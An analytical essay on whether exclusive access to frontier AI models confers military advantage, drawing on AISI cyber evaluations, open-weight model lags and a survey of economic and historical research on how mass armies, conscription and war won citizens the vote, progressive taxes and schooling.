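AISI tested versions without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions. OpenAI already limits access to advanced cyber capabilities as a matter of policy. According to Axios, it said in September 2026 that it would give GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

Outsiders may not know what the best models can do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. A company may gain more by using its best model to speed up its own research than by selling access to it, and may decide never to release some models. Comparisons of released models would then underestimate the leader's advantage.

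If access is this concentrated, companies may gain leverage over governments. Early in 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow the armed forces to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department called the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court. Meanwhile, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

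Anthropic's models were useful enough that its refusal mattered, but the department could punish the company and turn to a competitor. A firm with no close competitor would be in a stronger position. A government might then take control of the firm's computers or pay whatever the firm asked. In either case, the government and the company would bargain with each other, and the public would have little say except through elections and the law.

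The war with Iran is weaker evidence about the value of having the best model. The Maven system reportedly made American targeting much faster, but US forces still needed aircraft and missiles to hit the targets. The press reports also don't compare Maven with the same system running an older model, so the gain may have come mostly from connecting good data to a competent model.

### How far behind are the followers?

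Open-weight models give some idea of how long a lead lasts, since a state can use them without the developer's permission. In July 2026, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a lag of six to ten months means the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If the length doubles every 4.7 months instead, a lag of four to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This comparison is rough because the two growth estimates cover overlapping periods, but it does not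 show the followers closing the gap in ability. The lags also leave out any time the leading companies spend using a model before they release it. If that is three months, a lag of four to seven months is really seven to ten.

Low cost may make up for some of the difference. A long attack on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 70 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the cheaper model always failed at the same step, more attempts would not help. AISI's tests suggest this can happen. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to the 11th of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and then stalled.

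In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, and then published its parameters. The model completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, nevertheless judged it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, more than 40 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. A state can therefore download such a model freely and still lack the chips to run thousands of copies.

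The followers may also depend on the leaders more than the lag suggests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The more the followers' speed comes from distillation rather than their own discoveries, the more the leading companies would slow them down by keeping their best models to themselves.

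### What is a four-month lead worth?

A lead in models has military value only if an armed force can use it before rivals catch up. Mitre told senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. He also advised the government to give operators the technology and let them experiment, which fits Ding's diffusion theory better than it fits the case for a secret laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, likewise expect its effects to arrive only as fast as organisations can change how they work. How much the delay in adoption matters depends on the military operation.

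A cyber operation can begin almost at once. Four months is about 2,900 hours, enough for a single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra to make 190 consecutive attempts of median length for about $32,000. A hundred copies could make 19,000 attempts. Even if only one in a hundred worked against real, defended networks, the attacker would have broken in 190 times. Some of that access might go unnoticed and remain useful after rivals had caught up. However, Fearon notes that damage to command systems is likely to be temporary. An attacker who cannot follow it with troops or missiles may disrupt the enemy only briefly and prompt it to improve its security.

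**A drone campaign** gains more slowly. Suppose an army launches 5,000 drones a day, and better guidance software raises the share that hit from 40% to 50%, adding 500 hits a day. If engineers need one month to fit the software and rivals match it after four, the army gets three months of benefit, or about 45,000 extra hits. This could stop an offensive. But an enemy with the old software could match the daily hits by launching 6,250 drones, so the lead is worth no more than a 25% increase in drone production for three months. The software that flies the drone also has to run on a cheap chip, so it can't be a frontier model. The best model would help mainly by writing and testing the smaller model that runs on board.

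**A multi-year procurement programme** gains least from a lead in AI. Suppose a new missile takes two years to design and three years to put into production, and a frontier model doubles the speed of design. The leader finishes the design in 12 months. A rival that gets an equally good model four months later has 20 months of design work left and does it in ten, so it finishes in 14 months. The four-month lead in AI becomes a two-month lead in missiles, and the programme still takes about four years. Even if the model made design instantaneous, the leader would finish only four months ahead.

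This calculation assumes that the rival eventually gets an equally good model and that factories take as long to build as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse question both assumptions. They forecast that the leader will keep moving further ahead and that robots will eventually build the factories as well. But they estimate that a high-tech factory today usually takes one to three years to build, and even the fully automated industry in their example takes about two and a half years to double in size. A state that went to war in the meantime would fight mostly with the weapons it already had.

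Politics can cause delays that better models do not remove. Fearon describes an AI that invents a brilliant way to fight with swarms of drones. People who want different things must still choose the factories, settle arguments between branches of the armed forces and train the units. He suggests that the most important military advantage from advanced AI may go to whichever state uses it to make its arms industry far more productive, and that this will depend more on government and society than on the model. If so, the leader in AI could lose its advantage through bad administration.

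### Which military tasks reward the best model?

Concentrated access gives more power in some kinds of military work than in others. The table assumes a lead of several months that does not grow.

| Task | Value of having the best model | What else the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | High, and sometimes all-or-nothing | A small expert team, and forces ready to exploit the damage |
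| Protecting networks | High for finding weaknesses | Staff in thousands of organisations to fix them |
| Choosing targets | Moderate | Good data, sound judgement, and enough missiles and aircraft |
| Fighting with drones | Low to moderate | Mass production, trained crews and engineers near the front |
| Developing and building weapons | Low | Factories, suppliers and several years |
| Holding territory | Low | Large numbers of soldiers, or of robots that do not yet exist |

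If a research lead compounds as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, the values for drones and weapons development would rise, and the value for holding territory would perhaps rise eventually. The Zero Energy result makes their view more plausible than it was a year earlier, because it shows a model inventing new methods of attack without help. But a computer can work day and night on finding a way into a network, with immediate feedback, while most of the other tasks in the table involve physical things and other people.

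A ruler with exclusive access to the best model could launch cyber attacks with a small staff, but would need many skilled people across the country to protect it from a rival with a similar model. A single team can use the model to search a whole country's software for weaknesses, but it cannot install all the repairs. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that power and water systems may run for years without software updates, sometimes because they can never be switched off. Haigh advised British organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, disconnect old systems that they cannot monitor, and practise recovering from an attack. Hospitals, power companies and town councils all need competent people to do this.

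## Why would a ruler who needs soldiers share power?

In economists' models, a ruler shares power mainly because people may not believe his promise to keep paying them once he no longer needs them. He can order people to fight or to keep a power station's software secure, but an order gets him only the effort that his officers can see. To get the rest, he can offer money or a share of power. Money looks like the better choice for him, since voters may go on taxing him long after the danger has passed, but it works only if people trust him to keep paying.

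### A promise made in wartime

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, model a country that a rich elite governs and poorer citizens defend. It has a mass army, so it wins only if a large number of citizens fight hard. Events run in this order:

1. War breaks out. The elite promises the citizens nothing, a yearly share of its income, or the vote once the war is over. It cannot change the constitution during the fighting.
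2. Each citizen decides whether to fight hard. Officers catch only some of those who hold back, and anyone they catch loses all future payments.
3. If enough citizens fight hard, the country wins. Otherwise the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on.
4. Peace returns, and the elite keeps its promise or breaks it. If it breaks it, the citizens will not fight hard in the next war.

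Because a soldier who shirks may not be caught, the promised payments must be worth more than the effort of fighting. Suppose a rifleman would want a payment of 9 to accept the risks of fighting hard, officers would catch him nine times in ten if he hid, and he values a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment now. The future payments he would lose if caught must then be worth at least 9 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9), or about 11.

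A drone technician might do careful work for only 2. But if officers notice careless work only one time in five, she must stand to lose 2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2), which is also about 11. Safe work can therefore cost a ruler as much to motivate as dangerous work if it is hard enough to check. If better repair records raised the chance of catching careless work to four in five, the figure would fall below 3.

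### Why the vote can be more credible than money

In an invented example, the elite earns 100 a year and has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values 100 next year at 90 today. Winning the citizens' effort costs it 8 a year, whether it pays them directly or lets them vote for taxes that take the same amount. Starting now and continuing every year, that cost has a present value of 8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 80. Once peace is established, the chance of a new war is 2% each year.

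If defeat takes 30% of the elite's income, it costs 300 in present value, so during the war a concession worth 80 is a bargain. A few years into the peace, the elite sees things differently. By stopping the payments it saves 80, and it suffers for this only if another war comes. Call the expected cost of breaking the promise C. Next year there is a 2% chance of a war that the country will lose, and a 98% chance that the elite will face the same prospect again:

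C = 0.9 × (0.02 × 300 + 0.98 × C)

This gives a C of about 46. The elite would save 80 and expect to lose only 46, so it would stop paying. Citizens can work this out during the war, so the offer of money fails to make them fight.

If the elite promises the vote, it has to resist temptation only once, just after the war, because the citizens set the taxes themselves from then on. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that a new war is more likely at that moment than after a long peace. If the chance of a new war in the first year is 20%, refusing the vote has an expected cost of 0.9 × (0.20 × 300 + 0.80 × 46), or about 87. That is more than 80, so the elite grants the vote.

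This result depends entirely on the extra risk of war in the first year. If the chance of war were always 2%, the elite would lose the same 46 by refusing the vote as by stopping the payments, and they would refuse. In this example, the elite grant the vote only if the first-year chance is about 17% or more.

The table shows the same calculation for a mild and a severe defeat, with a 20% chance of war in the first year. The elite keeps a promise only if it would lose more than 80 by breaking it.

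| Share of income lost in defeat | Cost of defeat | Expected cost of stopping payments in settled peace | Expected cost of refusing the vote just after the war | What the elite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 8 | 14 | Nothing |
| 30% | 300 | 46 | 87 | The vote |
| 60% | 600 | 92 | 174 | Money |

When defeat costs only 50, the elite has no reason to make a concession. When it costs 600, the elite is frightened enough to keep paying even in settled peace, so it offers money and keeps power. In the full model, the elite also prefers to offer money because voters would set the highest tax that does not wreck the economy. Democracy is therefore most likely under an intermediate threat, which in this example is when defeat costs between about 28% and 52% of income.

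Just below that range, both the elite and the citizens lose. If defeat would take 20% of the elite's income, or 200, the elite would be willing to give up 80 to prevent it. But the citizens would not believe either promise, so the country would lose a war it could have afforded to win.

The payment needed to make citizens fight matters as much as the threat. If 4 a year were enough, the payments would have a present value of 40, less than the 46 the elite would lose by stopping them, so money would suffice at 30%. Ticchi and Vindigni prove a general version of this, in which the elite never grants the vote if the effort is a small enough burden on the citizens. This counts against the expectation that skilled technicians will win democracy. Repairing drones in a depot is much safer than assaulting a trench, so the model predicts that the elite will pay technicians well but not grant them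 the vote, unless their work is very hard to check.

### Can the ruler take it back, or pay in advance?

The model also assumes that the elite can never withdraw the vote. If a coup were easy, a promise of the vote would be little better than a promise of money. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper on that year's economics prize, says democracy is hard to reverse partly because parties and trade unions form that have much to lose, and because citizens gain more control over the army. It adds that all 27 countries classified as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. But that comparison leaves out the years in between, when Germany, democratic from 1919, became a dictatorship. Elites have sometimes withdrawn the vote, but this is harder than cancelling a payment.

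If rulers could make binding promises, they would not need to share power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows this with a simple model in which the elite and the masses can make enforceable agreements. The two sides strike a bargain and the elite stays in office, however strong the masses are. Anything that makes a ruler's payments dependable, such as a court he cannot overrule or a foreign bank that holds the money, therefore makes extending the vote less necessary.

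Russia pays recruits large signing bonuses before they fight, so they don't have to trust the government to pay them later. The money gets them into the army, but because they already have it, it gives them little reason to fight hard once they are there.

War may also change what citizens want. The citizens in Ticchi and Vindigni's model care only about income and effort, but many people in danger care more about protection. In *Democracy in the Trenches*, Zwittlinger argues that involvement in war makes autocracies more resilient and erodes democracies. She draws on the view that people develop democratic values only where they can take their survival for granted. If she is right, a frightened population may fight for an autocrat without asking for anything in return.

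### When the elite fears its own people

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) had already used the problem of broken promises to explain democracy, but with revolution as the threat. In its model, the poor can always overthrow the elite if they try, but a revolution destroys part of the economy. In some years it would destroy so much that nobody would attempt one, so the elite has no reason to pay the poor.

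Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a poor citizen earns 10 a year and the elite can transfer at most 5 to him. A revolution would leave him with 12 a year for good. At a discount factor of 0.9, revolution is worth 120 to him and democracy, which would give him 15 every year, is worth 150. If the elite makes transfers only when it feels threatened, their value depends on how often that happens:

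- With a threat in one year out of ten, he expects 100 from his own income, 5 now and 4.5 from later transfers. The total of 109.5 is less than 120, so only the vote will prevent a revolution.
- With a threat in every second year, later transfers are worth 22.5. The total is 127.5, and money is enough.

The poor may thus be less likely to win the vote if they are well organised, because the elite knows that it will soon have to satisfy them again. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, built a welfare state instead of extending the franchise. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute the welfare state to the severe danger of invasion. The German case fits both models, so it cannot show which threat mattered. In both models, a ruler keeps providing benefits if he expects to need his people again soon.

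Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper's proposition on when the elite chooses the vote and when it chooses money, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment in the *Journal of Politics*, notes. In the example above, a citizen who faces a threat year only once in ten, but is sure of getting the vote at the next one, values a single transfer now plus that prospect at about 129. He would accept this rather than revolt, so the elite can put off reform. But if the elite always put it off, he would stop expecting the vote and would revolt. The elite must therefore sometimes grant the vote, but not necessarily the first time it feels threatened.

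Some of the historical evidence is also disputed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 elsewhere in Europe. But Osborne's *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpreted Earl Grey's statements about Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which they quoted as evidence that he feared rebellion.

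### Hospitals, schools and hatred of the enemy

A ruler can motivate an army with more than money and votes. Alesina, Reich and Riboni (2020) argue in *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* that the best incentive depends on the size of the army. Suppose a ruler is willing to give up $100 million. Divided among 10,000 soldiers, it gives each of them $10,000, but divided among a million, it gives each only $100. If he instead spends it on hospitals worth $500 to every citizen, each soldier gets that $500 benefit however large the army is. With these invented figures, hospitals become the better incentive once the army exceeds 200,000 soldiers.

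Services motivate soldiers only if the soldiers would lose them in a defeat. Alesina and colleagues therefore expect rulers to favour services that a conqueror would not provide, such as schools that teach in the national language. They also expect services to motivate soldiers more where citizens want similar things from the state.

Indoctrination can also raise the value of victory. One kind teaches people to feel part of the nation and to value what its government provides. Rulers combine it with public services, since there is little point in teaching people to value a state that gives them nothing. The other kind teaches people to fear enemy rule, and it can replace services altogether. In the model, rulers who collect little tax, or whose enemy provides much better services, prefer to spread hatred of the enemy. Alesina and colleagues cite the historian Aristotle Kallis, who found that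 Nazi propaganda shifted from praising the regime to attacking Bolsheviks, Jews and plutocrats as belief in National Socialism crumbled.

Indoctrination matters a good deal for skilled workers because it may get a ruler effort that he would otherwise have to reward. A technician whose work is hard to check can demand a lot in return for doing it well, but one who has been taught to fear the enemy, and sincerely does, will do it well unsupervised.

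It may not work so smoothly, however. Alesina and colleagues assume that citizens do not resist it and, in their main model, that soldiers choose the level of effort that is best for the average citizen. In reality a soldier may prefer to let others fight, since it is harder for a ruler to exclude shirkers from public goods such as roads than to withhold their pensions. They report that their main results hold in a simpler version of the model that allows for this. But they leave out the possibility that rulers break their promises, so their model can explain why rulers provide hospitals and schools better than it can explain why they extend the vote.

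### What gives citizens leverage?

These models imply that citizens have leverage only if the ruler needs their effort and has a lot to lose without it. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, whom Ticchi and Vindigni quote, observed that the Latin American state "did not need the population, as soldiers or even as future workers". It could therefore exclude them without losing much.

The ruler must also have no cheap substitute for citizen soldiers. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, only citizens can serve, and all of them do, so they have a monopoly on military service. If the elite in the first example could hire equally good foreigners for 3 a year, it would not pay its own people 8. Coercion similarly reduces the ruler's need to share power when officers can easily see who is holding back, because punishment then costs less than reward.

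Finally, enough people must hold back at the same time. In a revolution, people must take a risk together, and the poor may miss their chance if each expects the others to stay at home. Withholding effort takes less organisation. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, after the ruler breaks a promise, each soldier stops expecting a reward and slacks without consulting the others. The soldiers need only share the belief that the ruler cheats. It is harder to make a demand as a group. Technicians who bargain one by one will probably ask for higher pay, since none of them can obtain the vote alone.

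Broad AI skill affects these conditions in opposite ways. It may lead an army to rely on skilled people in more of its work, but it also gives the ruler more people to choose from. Suppose an army needs 50,000 technicians:

- If 60,000 citizens have the skill, the army falls short once more than one in six refuse to serve.
- If a million have it, the army has enough technicians until more than 95% refuse.
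- If a million have it and the army comes to need 800,000 of them, it falls short once more than one in five refuse.

Technicians are easiest to replace in the second case, even though the population is far more skilled than in the first. Broad skill therefore gives citizens more leverage only if the army's need for skilled people grows about as fast as the supply of them.

Skilled people may find it easier to organise. The colleges and professional associations that spread a technology also put its users in touch with one another. A ruler could close the associations to prevent a strike, but technicians would then learn more slowly from each other's repairs.

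## Did mass armies win citizens the vote?

Since the early nineteenth century, countries that sent conscripts to war have been more likely than others to give the vote to more men, but no more likely to become democracies. Mass wars also led governments to tax the rich more heavily, and the fear of war led them to build schools. Yet some of the largest armies in history fought for dictators who gave their soldiers hardly any political rights.

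### How railways made mass armies possible

Before the railway, soldiers could march to a battle, but their food had to come by wagon or from nearby farms. Napoleon's armies kept moving partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that this supply problem limited the size of armies more than any lack of patriotism did. They collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and analysed 443 country-years of war, where a country-year is one power at war for one year.

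They first compared each country's wartime armies before and after three dates. The French Revolution, which began in 1789, is usually credited with introducing the idea of the nation in arms. In 1859 France became the first country to use railways on a major scale in a war. Cruise missiles became practical around 1970.

| Date | Change in army size | Change in share of population under arms |
|---|---|---|
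| 1789 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859 | About 2 million more | 2.1 percentage points more |
| 1970 | About 1.2 million fewer | 2.0 percentage points fewer |

France raised 732,000 men in 1794, twice its previous peak. But its army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's army of 1812, and Napoleon let wealthy men pay someone else to serve in their place.

Many other things changed around 1859, so the researchers added to the analysis each country's length of railway track and whether it had cruise missiles. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track went with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. With these additions, the unexplained jump in army size after 1859 shrank by about nine-tenths, but the jump in the share of the population under arms shrank by less than half.

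Onorato and colleagues address the possibility that governments built more railways because they wanted large armies. They report that governments under military threat tended to nationalise their railways, but that those which did so then laid less new track than others. Britain provides another check on whether railways helped armies grow. Between 1813 and 1917 its army grew by 1,231%, while its navy, which railways could help much less, grew by little more than 150%.

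The evidence that missiles ended the mass army is weaker. The share of people under arms was about 1.3 percentage points lower in great powers with cruise missiles, but there were few great-power wars after 1970 to compare. The same states were also acquiring other long-range weapons, including nuclear ones, which may explain part of the difference. If the analysis leaves out both world wars, the link with missiles disappears, while the link with railways mostly remains. Countries with missiles were also not clearly more likely to give up conscription.

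On its own, literacy had no positive link with the size of armies or the share of people under arms. But where railways were dense, more literate countries raised larger armies. Onorato and his co-authors use literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, so they take this to mean that patriotic feeling mattered only once armies could be supplied. The result also fits the idea that a capable public strengthens a state only when the state has the technology to make use of that capability. The figures count the people who served and don't measure how well they fought.

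The timing of voting reforms fits poorly with a simple link between the size of armed forces and citizens' rights. In wartime, the great powers had on average between 1.6% and 1.8% of their people under arms in each of the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and 3.4% in the twentieth. If citizens' leverage came only from the number serving, most of it should have appeared in the twentieth century, but many countries had already widened the vote in the nineteenth.

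### Conscription, war and the vote

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth trace the bargain between rulers and soldiers back to antiquity in *Forged Through Fire* (2016). In their account, rulers who needed money for war made concessions to the people who had it, and poorer people gained political rights when the state needed large numbers of them to fight. A king with money could hire soldiers instead, which helps explain why so many European wars did nothing for the poor. Sweden's army in 1632 equalled 19% of its population, the highest share in Onorato and colleagues' data, but in several important battles later in the Thirty Years' War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreigners.

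A long history can illustrate such a pattern, but its authors choose the cases. Ingesson and colleagues tested the link statistically. They began with 9,480 country-years and removed those in which all men could already vote. This left 1,371 country-years, with 47 extensions of the vote to men of additional social classes, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. They allowed for income, economic growth, urbanisation, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

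Countries were most likely to extend the vote when they had conscription and were at war. Their chance of doing so in a given year was then 11.9%, compared with 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not they were at war. The 2.3% and 1.5% figures are statistically indistinguishable, so conscription alone made no clear difference. If the yearly chance stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote at least once, compared with 6% for a country without it.

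Ingesson and his co-authors found no effect of conscription on reforms that gave the vote only to women. The countries in their data did not conscript women in large numbers, so an effect would probably have meant that something else explained the results for both men and women. War might have made governments more generous in general, for example, or reform might have been in fashion when the wars happened. But the check leaves out reforms that enfranchised men and women together, including Britain's in 1918.

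These results fit the idea that governments traded the vote for compulsory service better than the idea that they feared armed conscripts. A government that feared revolt would have reason to make other concessions too, such as over who chooses the ministers, and would be in most danger when the soldiers came home. If it wanted men to accept the draft, it could give the vote to just the people it was drafting. The United States did this in the 1860s, when immigrants who formally declared their intention to become citizens gained the vote and became liable for conscription.

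The study records only whether a country relied mainly on conscripts, not how many conscripts it had, so it can't show that a larger army wins more rights. With only 47 extensions, the wartime figure probably depends on a small number of cases. Conscription was clearly not necessary, since Britain widened the vote in 1867 and 1884 with an army of volunteers.

### No effect on democracy or coups

Ingesson and colleagues studied 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule and found no sign that conscription made a transition to democracy more likely, either in general or just after a war. This is compatible with the result on voting, because only three transitions to democracy in the countries with voting data happened in the same year as an extension of the vote. Most of the others involved different changes, such as making the government answer to parliament.

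Conscripts did not reliably protect democracies from coups either. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts took part in Chile's coup in 1973. French conscripts did help defeat the officers who tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle, by refusing to obey their immediate superiors, but Ingesson and his co-authors consider this an exception. Conscripts don't necessarily oppose a coup, and those who do may struggle to coordinate a refusal to take part. Conscript armies also depend on professional officers, whose attitude to democracy probably matters more than how the soldiers were recruited.

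These data do not support the idea that wide participation in defence keeps elected governments safe. Coups against democracies are rare, however, so a small protective effect could have gone undetected.

### Taxing the rich

Governments can compensate soldiers and their families without changing who votes, for example by taxing the rich more. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) examined the top rate of income tax in 20 countries over two centuries. Mass mobilisation for war was associated with a top rate 15 to 17 percentage points higher, while extending the vote had no such effect. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7% to 77% during the First World War, according to figures from their earlier work quoted by Michigan Radio. France introduced an income tax in 1915 with a top rate of 2%, which it had raised to 50% by 1919.

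Scheve and Stasavage explain this by fairness. They argue that if the state conscripts poor men but leaves rich men's money alone, people will want the rich to pay more tax. Events in Canada fit this closely. In April 1917 the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May and introduced income tax legislation in July, as trade unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth".

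Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments did not tax the rich just because wars are expensive and the rich have money. They point out that the governments most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Taxes also rose unevenly. In Britain between 1913 and 1918, total taxes on an income of £100 rose from 5.4% to 9.9%, while on £10,000 they rose from 8% to 42.5%.

In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) found a better way to separate the effect of fairness from that of debt, by comparing places that shared the national war debt but lost different numbers of men. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each percentage point increase in the death rate among local conscripts, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from places with heavy losses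 were also more likely to vote for taxes that fell mainly on the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev argues that fairness had its own effect, but does not claim that debt was unimportant.

Voters do not always respond this way. Tchaouchev cites research that found more support for the extreme right in parts of Germany with more war dead. Sacrifice may create a grievance without determining what people demand or whom they blame.

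Two other studies limit the claim about taxes. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the resources to prevent the increase. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports that countries with severe damage to factories and other capital raised these taxes much less, because they wanted to rebuild. These findings are hard to reconcile, since war damage should weaken the rich and make them easier to tax. Scheve and Stasavage, however, say that heavily damaged France responded about as strongly as Britain and the United States.

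The effect of war on taxes may also have depended on elections. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two models, mass war raised the top tax rate by about 1 percentage point where elections were not competitive and by 24 where they were. In the other, the figures were 11 and 16, and the gap could be due to chance. If the first model is closer to the truth, military service mostly strengthened people who could already vote a government out, and did little for those who had only their service to bargain with, such as people under a dictatorship.

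### Schools as preparation for war

Military need can also lead a ruler to make the population more skilled. In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) studied primary school enrolment in 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. They counted a country as having a rival if its leaders saw another state as a competitor, an enemy and a possible military threat. Countries with a rival sent more children to primary school. Nationalism might lead a country both to seek conflict and to build schools, so the researchers also looked at rivalries involving its neighbours, over which it had less control, and found a similar result.

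At the same level of threat, autocracies had more children in school than democracies, although democracies increased enrolment more when a threat appeared. Countries with higher enrolment were also more likely to win their next war, even after controlling for military spending and the size of both armies. That test does not control for income per head, which explained most of the apparent benefit of schooling in Beckley's analysis of battles.

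Rulers in France and Japan wanted schools to help defend the country. Many French people blamed their defeat by Prussia in 1870 on Prussia's better education. In the 1880s the education minister, Jules Ferry, made primary school free and compulsory, and lessons taught children that their first duty was to defend the country. In 1872 Japan's leaders, afraid of the Western empires, ordered four years of schooling for every child. They knew educated subjects might be less obedient, but thought ignorant ones were more dangerous to their plans. Enrolment rose from 28% of school-age children in 1873 to 98% in 1910.

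The Japanese government imposed education because it wanted stronger armies and industries. Angry taxpayers destroyed at least 2,000 of the new schools, mostly by burning them. It would be misleading to call the schools a concession, since the government was not granting something people had demanded to win their cooperation. A ruler who decides that he needs broad AI skill could impose training in the same way, and this would not show that his people had gained any power over him.

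### Mass armies without democracy

**Imperial Germany** supports the link between conscription and the vote, but shows how little the vote may change. All men over 25 could vote for the new empire's parliament in 1871, just after the war with France. But the chancellor answered to the emperor, and Prussia, by far the largest state, still gave richer taxpayers more weight in its own elections. In 1917, with millions of men at the front, the emperor promised to reform Prussian voting after the war, but the Prussian lower house rejected equal votes in 1918. Democracy came only that November, after military defeat and a naval mutiny. Since it took disobedience by armed men to win democracy after years of loyal service had failed to, the case fits the threat of revolt better than a bargain of votes for service.

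**The Soviet Union** had more than 11 million people in its armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Its 1936 constitution had already given every adult the vote, but each election had only one candidate. Many peasants hoped that the government would abolish the collective farms in return for their sacrifices, but it kept them. Stalin could punish reluctant soldiers ruthlessly, and the German invaders treated Soviet civilians so brutally that people had strong reasons to fight without being offered anything.

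This fits Ticchi and Vindigni's model, in which a ruler facing a severe enough threat keeps power to himself. But the model can explain either outcome too easily, because one can say afterwards that the threat was moderate if soldiers won the vote, and that it was severe or punishment was easy if they did not. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure the threat before knowing what the ruler conceded.

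North Korea has more than a million soldiers in a population of about 26 million. That share, over 4%, is larger in peacetime than the twentieth-century great powers averaged in war. Men serve for many years, yet elections offer only one approved candidate. The state watches its people closely, punishes families for one member's disloyalty and makes leaving the country very hard, so soldiers have few ways to withhold their service.

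Rulers without free elections have sometimes offered soldiers rewards other than the vote. Onorato and colleagues point out that while China's Communist army was fighting in the 1940s, land reform was abolishing the privileges of landlords. Its soldiers gained a more equal place in society, but not the power to remove the Communist Party.

This refutes the claim that a ruler who depends on a mass army must share power, but not the finding on conscription and the vote, which is about probabilities.

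### Did the gains last?

The vote has outlasted the mass army. Britain gave up conscription around 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. One would expect this if voters can use the vote to defend their other gains, whatever first persuaded the elite to grant it. France's free, compulsory primary schools have also survived, probably because they are useful in peacetime.

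High taxes on the rich lasted for decades but eventually came down. Juliana Londoño Vélez found that tax increases from mass wars persisted after the wars ended, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). But the top American income tax rate was 91% for most of the 1950s and had fallen to 28% by 1988. Scheve and Stasavage argue that as the wars receded, politicians could no longer appeal convincingly to equal sacrifice. They doubt that globalisation caused the fall, because they found no link between capital controls and top income tax rates.

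The timing fits their argument only roughly. The United States cut its top income tax rate from 91% to 70% in 1964 and 1965, while it was still drafting men and sending more to Vietnam. Scheve does not expect the old rates to return. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, he predicts that most future wars will rely on drones and professional soldiers, so nobody will be able to make the same case for taxing the rich.

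### Do these findings apply to skilled operators?

The first difficulty is the number of people who serve. Londoño Vélez counts a war as one of mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served, which would be more than 600,000 people in a country of 30 million. Ukraine's whole army is large enough to qualify, but its drone crews, at perhaps 80,000 or somewhat more, would not qualify on their own. If machines replaced the infantry and left only the crews, the war would fall outside the range of cases in which researchers have found an effect on taxes.

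The historical gains also seem to have been a response to danger rather than skill. Conscription was associated with wider voting rights only when conscripts were at war, and British voters moved left where more local men had died. A drone pilot whom the enemy is trying to kill could make the same appeal to fairness, but an engineer who updates the pilot's software from a safe city could not. She might be among the well-paid people whom others want to tax, and her leverage would have to come from being hard to replace. The studies of conscription provide little evidence about this kind of leverage, because most conscripts were easy to replace.

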